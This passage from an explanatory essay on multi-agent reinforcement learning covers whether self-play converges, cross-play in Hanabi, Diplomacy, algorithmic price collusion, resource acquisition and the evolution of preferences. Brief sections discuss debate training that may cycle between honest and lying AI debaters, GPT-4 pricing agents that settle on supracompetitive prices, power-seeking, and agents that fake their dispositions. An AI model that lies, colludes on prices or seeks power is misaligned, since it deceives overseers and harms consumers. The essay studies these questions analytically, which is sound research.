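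Researchers have proved that several such methods make the last policy converge in two-player zero-sum games, including the one Munos and colleagues use for human preferences. The proofs assume that the learner can adjust each probability separately or that the payoffs have a convenient shape. Experiments are needed to determine whether the methods work for large networks.

### Stratego

The board game Stratego is a demanding test of whether learning reaches an equilibrium. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks and tries to capture the opponent's flag, learning what an opposing piece is only when it fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em. Predictable players are easy to read, so playing well takes a lot of randomisation, and plain learning tends to cycle in games that require it.

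*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presented DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned by self-play with a penalty whose reference point moved in rounds. DeepNash reached the level of human experts without searching ahead. The paper claims that the procedure "empirically demonstrates convergence" to an approximate equilibrium, which is hard to check in a game of this size. No opponent could beat a policy very close to equilibrium by much on average over both colours. Yet *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best humans remained superior to every program, despite multimillion-dollar research efforts.

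Sokota and colleagues' own program, Ataraxos, starts training with a strong penalty and large updates, and reduces both over time. They describe this matching of update size to penalty as their core innovation, because it damps the cycles while still allowing quick early progress. The last two rows of the table above show the same dependence on a smaller scale. During play, Ataraxos also guesses at the opponent's hidden pieces, plays out possible moves, and makes one more update of the same kind for the current decision only.

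Training Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars. It then played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. The researchers had told Niemeijer that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and they paid him extra for every win and draw, so he had time and a reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against attendees.

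This is good evidence that regularised self-play can produce a strong final policy in a game that punishes predictability. It is much weaker evidence that the policy is near an equilibrium, because Niemeijer could study only his own games, whereas Kellin Pelrine beat KataGo after learning from an attacker that had trained against it at length. The result also doesn't show how much the penalty and the search each contributed. Straka and colleagues succeeded with a different method, and Rudolph and colleagues found that general-purpose methods did as well as specialised ones. Both results suggest that plain self-play may cycle less in practice than one would expect from theory.

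Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques to set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and to beat the leading programs at *dou dizhu*, in which two players team up against a third. Theorems about two-player zero-sum games do not cover these successes or that of Pluribus in six-player poker.

### Describing where learning stays

Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras, who contributed to both the 2022 theorem and the 2026 conjecture, argue that if learning needn't end at an equilibrium, theorists should describe where it does end. Biggar and colleagues' version of this proposal defines the "meaning" of a game as a function that takes a probability distribution over starting points and returns the probability that the replicator equation leads to each attractor. An attractor is a set that draws in everything nearby. It may be a single equilibrium or a region in which the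 players keep changing their strategies.

Charles Conley proved in the 1970s that every continuous system of this kind ends up in its chain recurrent set, so this approach always gives an answer, though the answer may be hard to compute. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that an efficient algorithm can list a game's attractors, but no one has proved it. Milionis and colleagues note that the chain recurrent set can change when the learning rule changes slightly. They recommend coarser descriptions because nobody knows a real learner's rule exactly.

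*α-Rank* (2019) introduced a practical method along these lines. It starts from a list of policies for each player and a table of their average results. A population represents each player, and everyone in it uses the same policy until a mutant with a different one appears. The mutant either takes over or dies out. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025), which applies the method to games that unfold over time, gives the probability of a takeover as

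ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

Here Δ is the mutant's gain in payoff, m is the population size and α is the strength of selection. With α = 1 and m = 10, a mutant that gains 1 takes over the population 63% of the time, while one that loses 1 takes over about once in 13,000 attempts. α-Rank scores each combination of policies by the share of time this process spends there in the long run. Rock, paper and scissors each score a third. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for research on games, α-Rank can rank policies that beat each other in a cycle, which Elo can't, and it remains practical in general games, unlike rankings based on Nash equilibria.

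When selection is strong, the process spends nearly all its time in what *α^α-Rank* (2019) calls sink components, groups of combinations that the players can't leave by making improvements. The two in Yongacoglu and colleagues' game are the equilibrium at Top and Left and the cycle through the four lower-right cells. A player has to accept a loss of 9 to leave the equilibrium, but the column player can leave the cycle at a loss of only 1 by moving from Centre to Left, after which the row player can gain 9 by moving to Top. α-Rank therefore gives almost all the weight to the equilibrium if selection is strong.

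That is a prediction about an extremely long process in which harmful mutations occasionally spread. A training run that enters the cycle may well end before one does. To predict a single run, it is more useful to ask which sink component it is likely to enter and what the policies in that component have in common. In this game, a learner caught in the cycle will play Middle or Bottom, but never Top, no matter when training stops.

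Predicting that learning will settle into an attractor is more informative when the attractor is small. In matching pennies, under the replicator equation, the players' strategies move around closed curves that together fill the space of mixed strategies. The only attractor is therefore the whole space, and the prediction rules nothing out. If we added a third action that always lost, the players would abandon it and keep cycling between the other two. We could then predict that a trained policy will almost never choose the losing action, but not whether it will favour heads or tails.

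The same distinction applies to debate, where Irving and colleagues feared a cycle between honesty and lying. If learning stays in a set that contains both honest and dishonest debaters, a developer who knows the set can learn at most how often a policy taken from training will lie. If every debater in the set is honest, the developer doesn't need training to converge. But to find that out, the developer has to examine the whole set, and in large games researchers can apply α-Rank only to policies they have already trained.

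## Whether separate training runs arrive at the same behaviour

A developer who can't predict which policies training will produce can train the same kind of agent several times and compare the results. If every run produces policies with a certain trait, that trait may be predictable even though the policies are not. But runs that share one trait can still differ in others. For example, agents in every run might learn to avoid collisions by all driving on the same side of the road, but the side could differ between runs, so agents from different runs could collide if they were put together.

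### Hanabi partners who have never met

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see everyone's cards but their own. They give each other a limited number of hints about colour or number, and try to play the cards of each colour in order. A perfect score is 25. Researchers measure agreement between runs by cross-play, in which they pair policies that learned separately. If one run produced the pair of policies (π₁, π₂) and another produced (ρ₁, ρ₂), their cross-play score is

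½ [J(π₁, ρ₂) + J(ρ₁, π₂)]

where J is the expected return. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 with themselves and 2.52 with one another. One agent hinted the fifth colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner it was paired with took this hint as a signal to play its second card.

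The twelve agents differed in network design as well as in random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, which probably widened the gap. Hu and colleagues also tested a published self-play agent, which scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed. That agent isn't typical either, because they picked it for doing well in cross-play. Twenty members of a board game club averaged only 9.15 with it.

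Other-Play addresses this by shuffling the colours separately for each player during training, so partners can't settle on a special meaning for a particular colour. A game with ten levers illustrates the idea. Two strangers each pull a lever and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each, and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, so two agents from different runs match about one time in nine. An agent that can't tell the nine apart does better with the tenth lever, which scores 0.9 with any partner that reasons the same way. In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32, and to 22.07 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards were playable. It works less well with more players. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that three-player Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but 17.36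 with agents from other runs.

More recently, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues got nearly complete agreement between runs from an ordinary policy-gradient method by changing one setting (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025). They increased the entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for spreading its probability over many actions. After training, they made each agent always take its most probable action. The table gives average Hanabi scores over four or five runs per setting.

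| Players | Low bonus, same run | Low bonus, different runs | Higher bonus, same run | Higher bonus, different runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

We can see why this works in the coordination game, where two agents earn 10 if they choose the same convention. If the partner chooses A with probability q, an agent trained with an entropy bonus of strength α comes to rest at

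p = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(2q − 1)/α))

where p is its own probability of choosing A. If α is below 5, two agents can come to rest near either convention, and chance early in training decides which. If α is above 5, the only resting point is p = q = 1/2, so all runs agree. But they agree on tossing a coin, which earns 5 instead of 10. The bonus helps more when the game also has a safe option. In an example from the paper, two agents earn 2 each if both choose the first action or both choose the second, and −2 if one chooses each. A third action earns 1 whatever the partner does. Against a partner who acts at random, the first two actions average 1/3, so the third looks best to every learner, and always choosing it works with every partner.

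Forkel and colleagues prove that in any finite cooperative game, a large enough bonus leads the learner to the same policy from every starting point. The proof assumes that the learner adjusts each probability separately and follows the exact gradient continuously. An earlier version of the proof also covered noisy, step-by-step updates, but they found a mistake in that part and withdrew it. The shared policy may be bad. In Yokai, another cooperative game, the gap between runs closed only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn to play.

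All these comparisons use one group's code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) imitated independent developers by varying details of the program that trains Other-Play agents in Yokai. Agents scored 4.89 with partners from the same implementation and 4.85 with partners from different ones. This is encouraging for generalising from several seeds, but the study covers only one game and one method. The researchers had also discarded half of their 22 implementations because those agents played poorly even with themselves.

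A low cross-play score shows that two policies don't work well together, but they may still be alike in ways that matter. With the low entropy bonus, every run produced agents that scored above 24 with themselves. One or two runs would have been enough to predict that result, but not what a particular hint would mean in the next run. Swapping the colours in one agent's conventions would give an agent that plays equally well but fails with the original. Cross-play scores can also be low without any difference in strategy. Some methods look for diverse policies by training agents to do well with themselves and badly with each other, and *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* points out that such agents often just learn to sabotage the game when they meet an unfamiliar partner.

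### Conventions that language models find natural

Language models might do better, since they have read much of the same text and could draw on the same human conventions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a small game. The first player sees a cat or a dog and can turn a light on or leave it off. The second player sees only the light and guesses the animal. Both players earn 10 if the guess is right and lose 10 if it is wrong. The first player can instead pay 5 to show the animal directly. If the partner is equally likely to read the light either way, using the light earns 0 on average and showing the animal earns 5.

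Most of the models signalled anyway. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that neither convention was better, then chose "on" for cat, reasoning that action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2 reasoned that "on" naturally means dog, because a light is a warning. Gemini used its convention consistently enough to succeed when paired with itself. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, the share of the time it showed the animal fell from about 75% to about 5%, and it turned the light on for both animals, so the light carried no information.

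More capable models were not reliably better. Two small open models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, found the safe policy, while much larger ones didn't. When the models shared a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they showed the animal consistently. As with Other-Play, the agents agreed once their designers had agreed on something in advance. The instruction had a drawback in other games, where it made the models play safe even when they had time to establish a convention.

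### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

In Hanabi, agents from different training runs fail when they play together. In competitive games with more than two players, an agent can fail because the other players all follow different conventions from its own. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory in Europe and reveal their moves simultaneously. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without human data, on the version in which players can't exchange messages.

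DORA decisively beat top human players in a two-player variant of Diplomacy, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, six copies of DORA overwhelmingly beat a single copy of any other program. But a single DORA among six copies of another program did slightly worse than earlier search-based agents that had learned from human games. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning (2022)*, which builds on DORA, describes DORA's play among six human-like agents as poor.

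Equilibrium theory would predict this, because policies from different equilibria always form an equilibrium together in a two-player zero-sum game but may not in a seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues conclude that DORA plays strongly within an equilibrium very different from the one people play. When they applied the same training to a model that had first learned to imitate people, the resulting program beat earlier programs both when one copy played against six opponents and when six copies played against one. The starting point of training affected the style of play it reached. However, the experiment compares DORA with programs based on human play, so it doesn't show how much two runs of DORA would differ from each other.

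### When the runs agree on the worse outcome

Separate runs can also agree on an outcome that none of the players would choose. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, studied games of trust such as the Stag Hunt. Let both hunters earn a if they hunt the stag together and d if they both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns b and the stag hunter earns c. Hunting the stag is the better choice only if the partner does so with a probability above

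t = (d − c) / (a − b + d − c)

If both hunters start with a probability of hunting stag below t, policy gradients lead both of them to hare. If the starting probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability t², so the chance of reaching the better equilibrium is at most 1 − t². With the payoffs used earlier (4, 3, 0 and 2 for a, b, c and d), t is 2/3 and that chance is at most 56%. If a lone stag hunter instead loses 100 and two hare hunters earn 1 each, t is about 0.99 and the chance is at most about 2%, so separate runs would mostly end with both hunting hare.

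Tang and colleagues' solution is to train agents on many versions of the game with randomised payoffs, test the resulting policies in the original game, and continue training the best pair there. In the Stag Hunt, they prove that training on N random versions produces the better equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. For ten versions, that probability is above 99%, while ten ordinary runs, each with a 2% chance of success, would produce it at most 18% of the time.

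Reward randomisation was also tested on Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In a version with no penalty for losing mass, a population of ordinary learners earned 3.3 on average and never learned to cooperate, while agents trained with randomised rewards earned 8.9. In the standard version, the ordinary learners sometimes cooperated, and the gap was smaller, at 3.8 against 4.3 for the agents trained with randomised rewards. Each result comes from three seeds. Ordinary runs can agree with one another and still miss a better equilibrium that the game allows, so their agreement is evidence only about where that training procedure tends to go from its usual starting points.

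### Prices above the competitive level

The choice of learning rule can matter as much as the starting point. The best-known example is economists' debate over whether pricing algorithms collude. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) let Q-learners that could see the previous period's prices act as sellers in a simulated market. The sellers couldn't communicate, yet they consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut its rival, the rival lowered its price too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Calvano and colleagues interpreted this as a learned punishment that makes undercutting unprofitable.

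Others think the high prices may come from a failure to explore. Suppose two sellers earn 3 each if both charge a high price and 1 each if both charge a low one. If only one charges the low price, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. When this Prisoner's Dilemma is repeated, a patient seller has a reason to keep its price high if the other will punish a cut. Two Q-learners with no memory of earlier prices can't punish a cut, but they can still settle on the high price. Suppose both try the low price together early on, and each records a value of 1 for it. They later try the high price together and record 3. If they have stopped exploring by then, both will charge the high price forever, and neither will try undercutting the other, which would earn it 5.

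Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argue that apparent collusion can arise this way. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes showed that the update rule matters too. In their simulations, learners that updated only the value of the price they had charged kept prices high, while learners that also worked out what other prices would have earned ended up pricing near the competitive level. The reaction to a forced price cut is evidence that Calvano and colleagues' sellers had learned more than my two-price example requires. But it shows deterrence only if undercutting is unprofitable once the rival has responded and the high price survives when the learners explore more thoroughly.

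The sellers may keep prices high because they have learned to punish price cuts, or because they haven't explored enough. More exploration should leave prices high in the first case and lower them in the second. So even if Q-learners set high prices in nearly every run, other learners in the same market may not.

Language models reach high prices without any training on the market itself. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pricing agents based on GPT-4 quickly settled above the competitive level, and that seemingly harmless changes in the wording of their instructions affected how far above it they settled. Too little trial and error can't fully explain these prices, since the models start with knowledge of markets and price wars. Runs that share a pretrained model also share that knowledge, so agreement between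 them is weaker evidence about the game than agreement between learners that started without prior knowledge.

### Strategies that recur

The evidence that separate runs arrive at the same behaviour is better where the rules of the game leave few good responses to an opponent. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained hiders and seekers in a simulated world with boxes and ramps that they could move or lock in place. The hiders scored by staying out of sight. They first ran away, then learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, so the hiders began to lock the ramps before the seekers could reach them. Later the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking the boxes as well.

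Much of this order follows from the payoffs. Locking a ramp doesn't help the hiders until seekers use ramps, and seekers don't need ramps until there is a wall to climb. Someone who knew the list of strategies could therefore have predicted the order without running the experiment. Predicting the list itself would have been much harder, because strategies such as riding a box depended on a quirk in how the simulation let agents move, which the researchers hadn't anticipated.

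*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) compared separate runs in Core War, a game in which small programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. In each round, a language model proposes and modifies warriors, and the search keeps those that do best against the champions of all previous rounds. Warriors evolved in a single round against one opponent were usually specialists. Together they could beat or match 283 of 294 human-written warriors, but each beat only about 28%. Over more rounds, the champions did better against human-written warriors they had never met, and champions from independent runs became more alike in behaviour.

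Kumar and colleagues report convergence in what the warriors do, which is little evidence of convergence in how they are written. Source code and performance are only loosely related in this game. A simple statistical model given only the code explained about 46% of the variation in how widely warriors succeeded. Whether warriors count as behaving alike also depends on the measure used. During the search, the program sorts warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they cover, and keeps the best warrior of each kind. Two warriors could be similar on both measures and still win by different means, or differ widely on both and beat the same opponents.

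The paper compares the result to convergent evolution, such as the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals. The explanation is plausible, because a warrior that has to beat a long list of opponents can't rely on a trick that works against only one of them. The list also changes proportionally less with each round, since the tenth champion is only one of the next warrior's ten opponents. But the same language model suggested changes in every run, and its tendencies could make the runs converge even where the game doesn't. Repeating the experiment with different models, or with random changes, would help separate the two effects.

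Separately trained programs can also share weaknesses. The ring attack on KataGo also beat Go programs that other developers had trained separately, though much less often than it beat KataGo. The programs' superhuman play alone would not have led anyone to expect a shared weakness.

### Whether acquiring resources recurs

These cases suggest, as a rough rule, that a trait tends to recur across runs if it raises the score against nearly all the opponents or partners that a policy meets in training. Skill at Hanabi does this, and so does locking up ramps once seekers know how to use them. The meaning of a hint doesn't, because its value depends entirely on the partner. The rule fails when learners don't discover what would raise their score, as with the sellers who stop exploring, and the runs may then share a mistake instead.

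Acquiring resources could easily pass this test in many games. The hiders' reward didn't mention boxes or ramps, yet they learned to control both and deny them to the seekers. In terms of the POWER argument, they reduced what the seekers could achieve. In Core War, a warrior survives as long as one of its processes is running, so starting more of them helps it survive when some are killed. If champions from every run started many processes, that would be good evidence that training repeatedly favours one kind of resource. A general fall in behavioural diversity isn't enough to show this.

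Even then, the evidence would concern one goal. The claim that agents seek power covers a wide range of goals, so researchers would have to vary the reward as well as the seed to test it. Tang and colleagues did vary the reward, and their agents didn't always try to hold on to resources. In Agar.io, mass is both the main resource and the source of reward. But when the two agents shared their rewards fully, the smaller one rarely hunted and instead waited in a corner for the larger one to eat it. With another reward, the agents took turns splitting off part of themselves for the other to eat. Since this version of the game had no penalty for losing mass, each meal added to the total reward.

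The experiments show that agents learn to control particular resources when doing so helps them score, and to give them away when that scores better. I don't think they show that agents learn to acquire resources or options whatever they are trained to do. A fairer test would use a game in which resources are useful but earn no reward themselves, train agents on many rewards with several seeds for each, and count how often they gather more than their task requires. It would also have to vary the opponents, because a stockpile that helps against one population may only attract attacks from another.

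## Whether learners that score well have scoring well as their goal

Tang and colleagues changed the reward and watched how their agents' behaviour changed. Economists who study the evolution of preferences ask the reverse question of whether selection for the highest earners favours agents that want to earn the most. In a fixed environment, an agent that wants payoff and is good at getting it can't do worse than an agent with another aim. But if other agents respond to what an agent wants, that agent may do better by wanting something other than payoff. A stable difference between what an agent acts to maximise and the payoff that determines whether it spreads is called a disposition.

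### A firm that wants its rival to lose

A small example shows how a disposition can pay. It doesn't come from a published paper, although it uses a standard model of competition. Two firms sell the same product, production costs nothing, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, the first earns

U₁ = (12 − q₁ − q₂) q₁

Its most profitable output is (12 − q₂)/2. If both firms maximise profit, each produces 4, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

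Now suppose the first firm subtracts w times its rival's profit from its own, so that it maximises U₁ − wU₂. Setting the derivative to zero gives

q₁ = [12 − (1 − w) q₂] / 2

With w = 1, the rival's output drops out of the formula, and the first firm produces 6 whatever the rival does. A profit-maximising rival that knows this produces 3. The price is then 3, so the spiteful firm earns 18 and its rival earns 9. The spiteful firm earns 2 more than it would if it were trying to maximise its profit. A profit-maximiser couldn't get the same result by threatening to produce 6, because against an output of 3 it would rather produce 4.5, and the rival would know that.

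A little spite also raises the first firm's profit. Against a profit-maximising rival, the outputs are q₁ = 12(1 + w)/(3 + w) and q₂ = 12/(3 + w). The table splits the change in the first firm's profit into the loss if the rival still produced 4 and the gain from the rival cutting back.

| Weight on rival's profit | Loss from producing too much | Gain from rival's cutback | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
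| 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| 0.01 | 0.0007 | 0.05 | 16.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.55 | 16.48 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 18 |

When the weight falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the gain shrinks about tenfold and the loss about a hundredfold. A small enough amount of spite therefore always produces a net gain in this market.

### Almost every game in a large class

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, prove that this is normal. They consider games in which players choose from a continuous range of actions, such as output or effort. A player of type τ maximises its true payoff plus a distortion, which is zero when τ = 0. The distortion could be spite, altruism, concern for status or overconfidence. If y₁ and y₂ are the equilibrium actions, a slight distortion changes the first player's true payoff at the rate

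(∂U₁/∂y₁)(dy₁/dτ) + (∂U₁/∂y₂)(dy₂/dτ)

The first term is the effect of the player's own change in behaviour. It is zero because a payoff-maximiser has already chosen the action at which small changes make no difference. The second term is the effect of the opponent's response, and Heifetz and colleagues show that it is nonzero for almost every combination of payoffs and distortions. A small τ with the same sign as the second term raises the player's payoff. In the market example, a little spite raises the payoff and a little altruism lowers it.

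Selection therefore can't end with a population of only payoff-maximisers. If the population came close to that state, types with a small distortion in the right direction would earn more than the payoff-maximisers and grow at their expense. This holds for any process in which types that earn more grow faster, including the replicator equation. The theorem doesn't establish which disposition will take over or that payoff-maximisers will die out.

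Heifetz and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies to delegation. In almost every game of this kind, a player gains by sending a delegate whose preferences differ from its own, provided the other players know those preferences. So a company that sends an AI agent to negotiate or set prices might have a reason to give it aims the company doesn't share.

### Where the weight settles

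In the market example, we can work out how much spite selection produces. Suppose the second firm has a weight of its own, w₂. Its output is then [12 − (1 − w₂) q₁]/2, so the first firm's profit is

U₁ = q₁ [6 − (1 + w₂) q₁/2]

This is highest when q₁ = 6/(1 + w₂), and the first firm's most profitable weight is the one that leads it to produce this amount. If both firms have the same weight w, each produces 12/(3 − w). For that weight to be the most profitable reply to itself, the two outputs must be equal:

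12/(3 − w) = 6/(1 + w), which gives w = 1/3

Each firm then produces 4.5, the price is 3, and each earns 13.5. A firm with any other weight earns less against such a rival. A profit-maximiser, for instance, produces 3.6 and earns 12.96. If all firms share a weight below one third, a slightly more spiteful firm does better than the rest, and if they share a weight above one third, a slightly less spiteful one does. A weight that changes in small steps therefore settles at one third. Each firm then earns less than the 16 it would earn if both maximised profit, but neither can gain by switching back alone.

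The direction of the distortion depends on the game. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), a companion paper by the same three economists, lets one player's action reduce the return on the other's by a factor b, which is 1 in the market example. Selection then leads to a weight of −b/(2 + b) on the other player's payoff. If b is −0.4, each player's effort makes the other's more productive, the weight is +0.25, and the population becomes moderately altruistic. The paper proves convergence from any initial mix of types only for b between −0.5 and 0 or between 0 and 0.4. The market example lies outside those ranges, although the formula gives the same one third there.

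### Games outside the theorem

"Almost every game" leaves out the kind in which self-play has had its best-known successes. In a two-player zero-sum game, a payoff-maximiser already gets the value of the game in equilibrium, and no disposition can get more than that against an opponent that plays a best response. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a chess program to want something other than winning. (Zero-sum games don't contradict it, because payoffs that cancel exactly are an exceptional case among all possible payoffs.)

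The theorem also doesn't cover games with only a few possible actions, because a small distortion may not change anyone's choice. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who cares very slightly about the other still defects. Larger distortions can matter in such games, so Heifetz and colleagues say they need a different analysis. Infinitely repeated games are difficult for another reason, which is that they usually have many equilibria close together, and whether a disposition helps can depend on which one the players move to.

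### Aims that opponents can't see

The market example also assumes that the rival knows the first firm's aims. If the rival doesn't know them and expects the usual output of 4, it produces 4 itself. The spiteful firm then takes the loss in the table without the gain, and earns 12 instead of 18 when w = 1.

Heifetz and colleagues calculate what happens between these extremes. In their version, the distortion is overconfidence, meaning that a firm overestimates the highest price buyers would pay. Suppose the true figure is 12 and b is 0.5. If firms always observe each other's bias, selection leads them to overestimate the figure by 0.63. If they observe it half the time, the error is 0.32, and if they observe it a tenth of the time, the error is 0.06. The error is zero only if firms never observe each other's bias.

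Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya (2007) studied games with finitely many actions and allowed every possible preference, instead of a single family such as degrees of spite. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (Wang and Wu, 2026) summarises the main findings of the 2007 study, which are that only efficient outcomes survive when players can see one another's preferences and that self-interested behaviour survives when they can't.

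This seems to conflict with the market example, where visible aims lead to spite and lower profits. The results differ because aims in that example can vary only in the weight they put on the rival's profit. Suppose newcomers enter the spiteful market and behave like everyone else towards the existing firms, but produce only 3 each when they recognise one another. Each then earns 18 from such a meeting, compared with the usual 13.5, so the newcomers spread. No weight on the rival's profit produces this behaviour. To predict what selection will favour, we need to know which aims can arise as well as which aims others can see.

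Even rare recognition can be enough. Take the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5 for defecting alone, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. In a population of defectors, let newcomers cooperate when they recognise one another and defect otherwise. If each player independently recognises the other with probability p, a newcomer who meets a newcomer earns

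3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

on average. This is above 1 for every positive p, and newcomers earn 1 against defectors, as defectors do. The newcomers can therefore spread however rare recognition is. Tu and Juang (2018), in *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations*, extend the approach to games in which each role has its own population. They also find a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual defection is unstable whenever players have any chance of observing preferences.

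These results assume that a player who sees another's preferences sees them clearly. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, shows that if the signal of those preferences is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium (one in which any player who switched strategy alone would do worse) is stable, no matter how often players receive the signal. Newcomers who can hardly tell one another from defectors would cooperate with defectors too. In training, an opponent that occasionally identifies a policy's aims with certainty could therefore matter more than one that always has a vague idea of them.

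### Aims that players can fake

A player might do best by appearing to have a disposition while actually maximising its payoff. *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (Heller and Mohlin, 2019) models the ability to deceive as evolving alongside preferences. Greater sophistication directly reduces a player's payoff but gives the player some chance of deceiving less sophisticated opponents. A deceiver sees the opponent's preferences and can make the opponent believe anything about what the deceiver will do.

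They find that in almost all games, only efficient outcomes can be stable, even when deception is easy and has a low cost, though there may be no stable outcome. If players have some way to punish one another, an efficient outcome is stable only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception. To calculate the effective cost, divide the cost of each level of extra sophistication by the chance that it deceives the least sophisticated opponent, then take the smallest result.

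In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, defecting against a cooperator gains 2. Suppose there is one higher level of deception, which lowers a learner's payoff by 0.5. If it succeeds a fifth of the time, the learner loses 2.5 per successful deception, which is more than the gain, so cooperation can be stable. If it succeeds half the time, the loss is only 1 and cooperation can't be stable. Better deception can therefore undermine a cooperative disposition even when that disposition would be advantageous if everyone were honest about theirs.

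Partner choice can help cooperative players when preferences are hidden. In Wang and Wu's model, agents can leave a match and form another. The preferences that prevail are "parochial", meaning that agents with them value interactions only with their own kind, and want the highest joint payoff from those. Such an agent loses nothing it values by leaving a match with a different kind, even if it can't be sure whom it will meet next. Most self-play doesn't offer this choice, since the training program decides who plays whom.

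### When training meets the conditions

For a disposition to pay in training, opponents must respond to it, and the learner's score must include the benefit of their response.

Shared weights don't by themselves satisfy the first condition. A policy that plays its own copy always meets an opponent with the same aims, but that opponent doesn't necessarily respond to those aims. Suppose two copies of one policy play the market game and produce q each. An ordinary policy-gradient update changes each copy's output as if the other's were fixed, so the change in q has the same sign as 12 − 3q, and q settles at 4. If training instead compared whole policies by what they earn against themselves, it would maximise q(12 − 2q) and settle at 3, which earns each copy 18. Neither procedure produces the spiteful outcome, in which one firm's aims cause the other to cut back.

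Long interaction comes closer, because the rival can observe the firm's behaviour and adapt without knowing its aims. Heifetz and colleagues note that in important classes of games, repeated play can reach an equilibrium even if the players know very little about each other. Suppose a firm always produces 6, and its rival starts at 4 and then chooses the best reply to the firm's previous output. The firm earns 12 in the first round and 18 in every later one. From the fourth round on, its total earnings exceed those of a firm that earns 16 every round.

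The learner's training also has to give enough weight to those later rounds. With a discount factor γ, always producing 6 beats earning 16 a round only if

12 + 18γ/(1 − γ) > 16/(1 − γ)

which requires γ to be above two-thirds. A training program that scored each round separately would penalise the first large output and never credit it with the rival's response.

An opponent can also adapt between games, as in population training. But if the learner's policy changes just as quickly, the opponent has nothing stable to respond to. Heifetz and colleagues explicitly assume that preferences evolve more slowly than players learn to respond to them. Training has roughly this structure when a fast level learns behaviour and a slow level selects what the fast level learns from.

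### Capture the Flag

DeepMind built such a system for Capture the Flag, a team game in which players try to carry off the other side's flag. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg et al., 2018) describes how a population of agents was trained on a first-person version of the game. Each agent had its own internal reward, because the reward for winning came too late and too rarely to learn from easily. According to the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the training had two levels. The inner level trained each agent to maximise its internal reward. The outer level replaced weak agents with altered versions of better ones and adapted the internal rewards in the process.

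The trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents. Human participants in a survey also rated the agents as more collaborative than people. So selection for winning can produce agents that win even when it shapes a quantity other than winning for them to learn from.

This is weaker evidence for the theorem than the resemblance suggests. The internal rewards were useful regardless of how anyone responded, because they gave an agent feedback on its progress long before the game ended. A lone agent with a distant reward would benefit in the same way. The contest between the two teams is also close to a zero-sum game, where a visible disposition can't help against an opponent that plays a best response. Such a disposition might still help between teammates, who could rely on an agent that cared about defending the flag, for example. Researchers could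 test this by evolving internal rewards alongside teammates that adapt and alongside teammates that don't, then comparing the results.

The experiment also doesn't show what goals the agents had. The internal reward determined their updates, and Turner's objection to treating a reward signal as a system's goal applies to it as much as to an ordinary reward.

### Learners that shape their opponents

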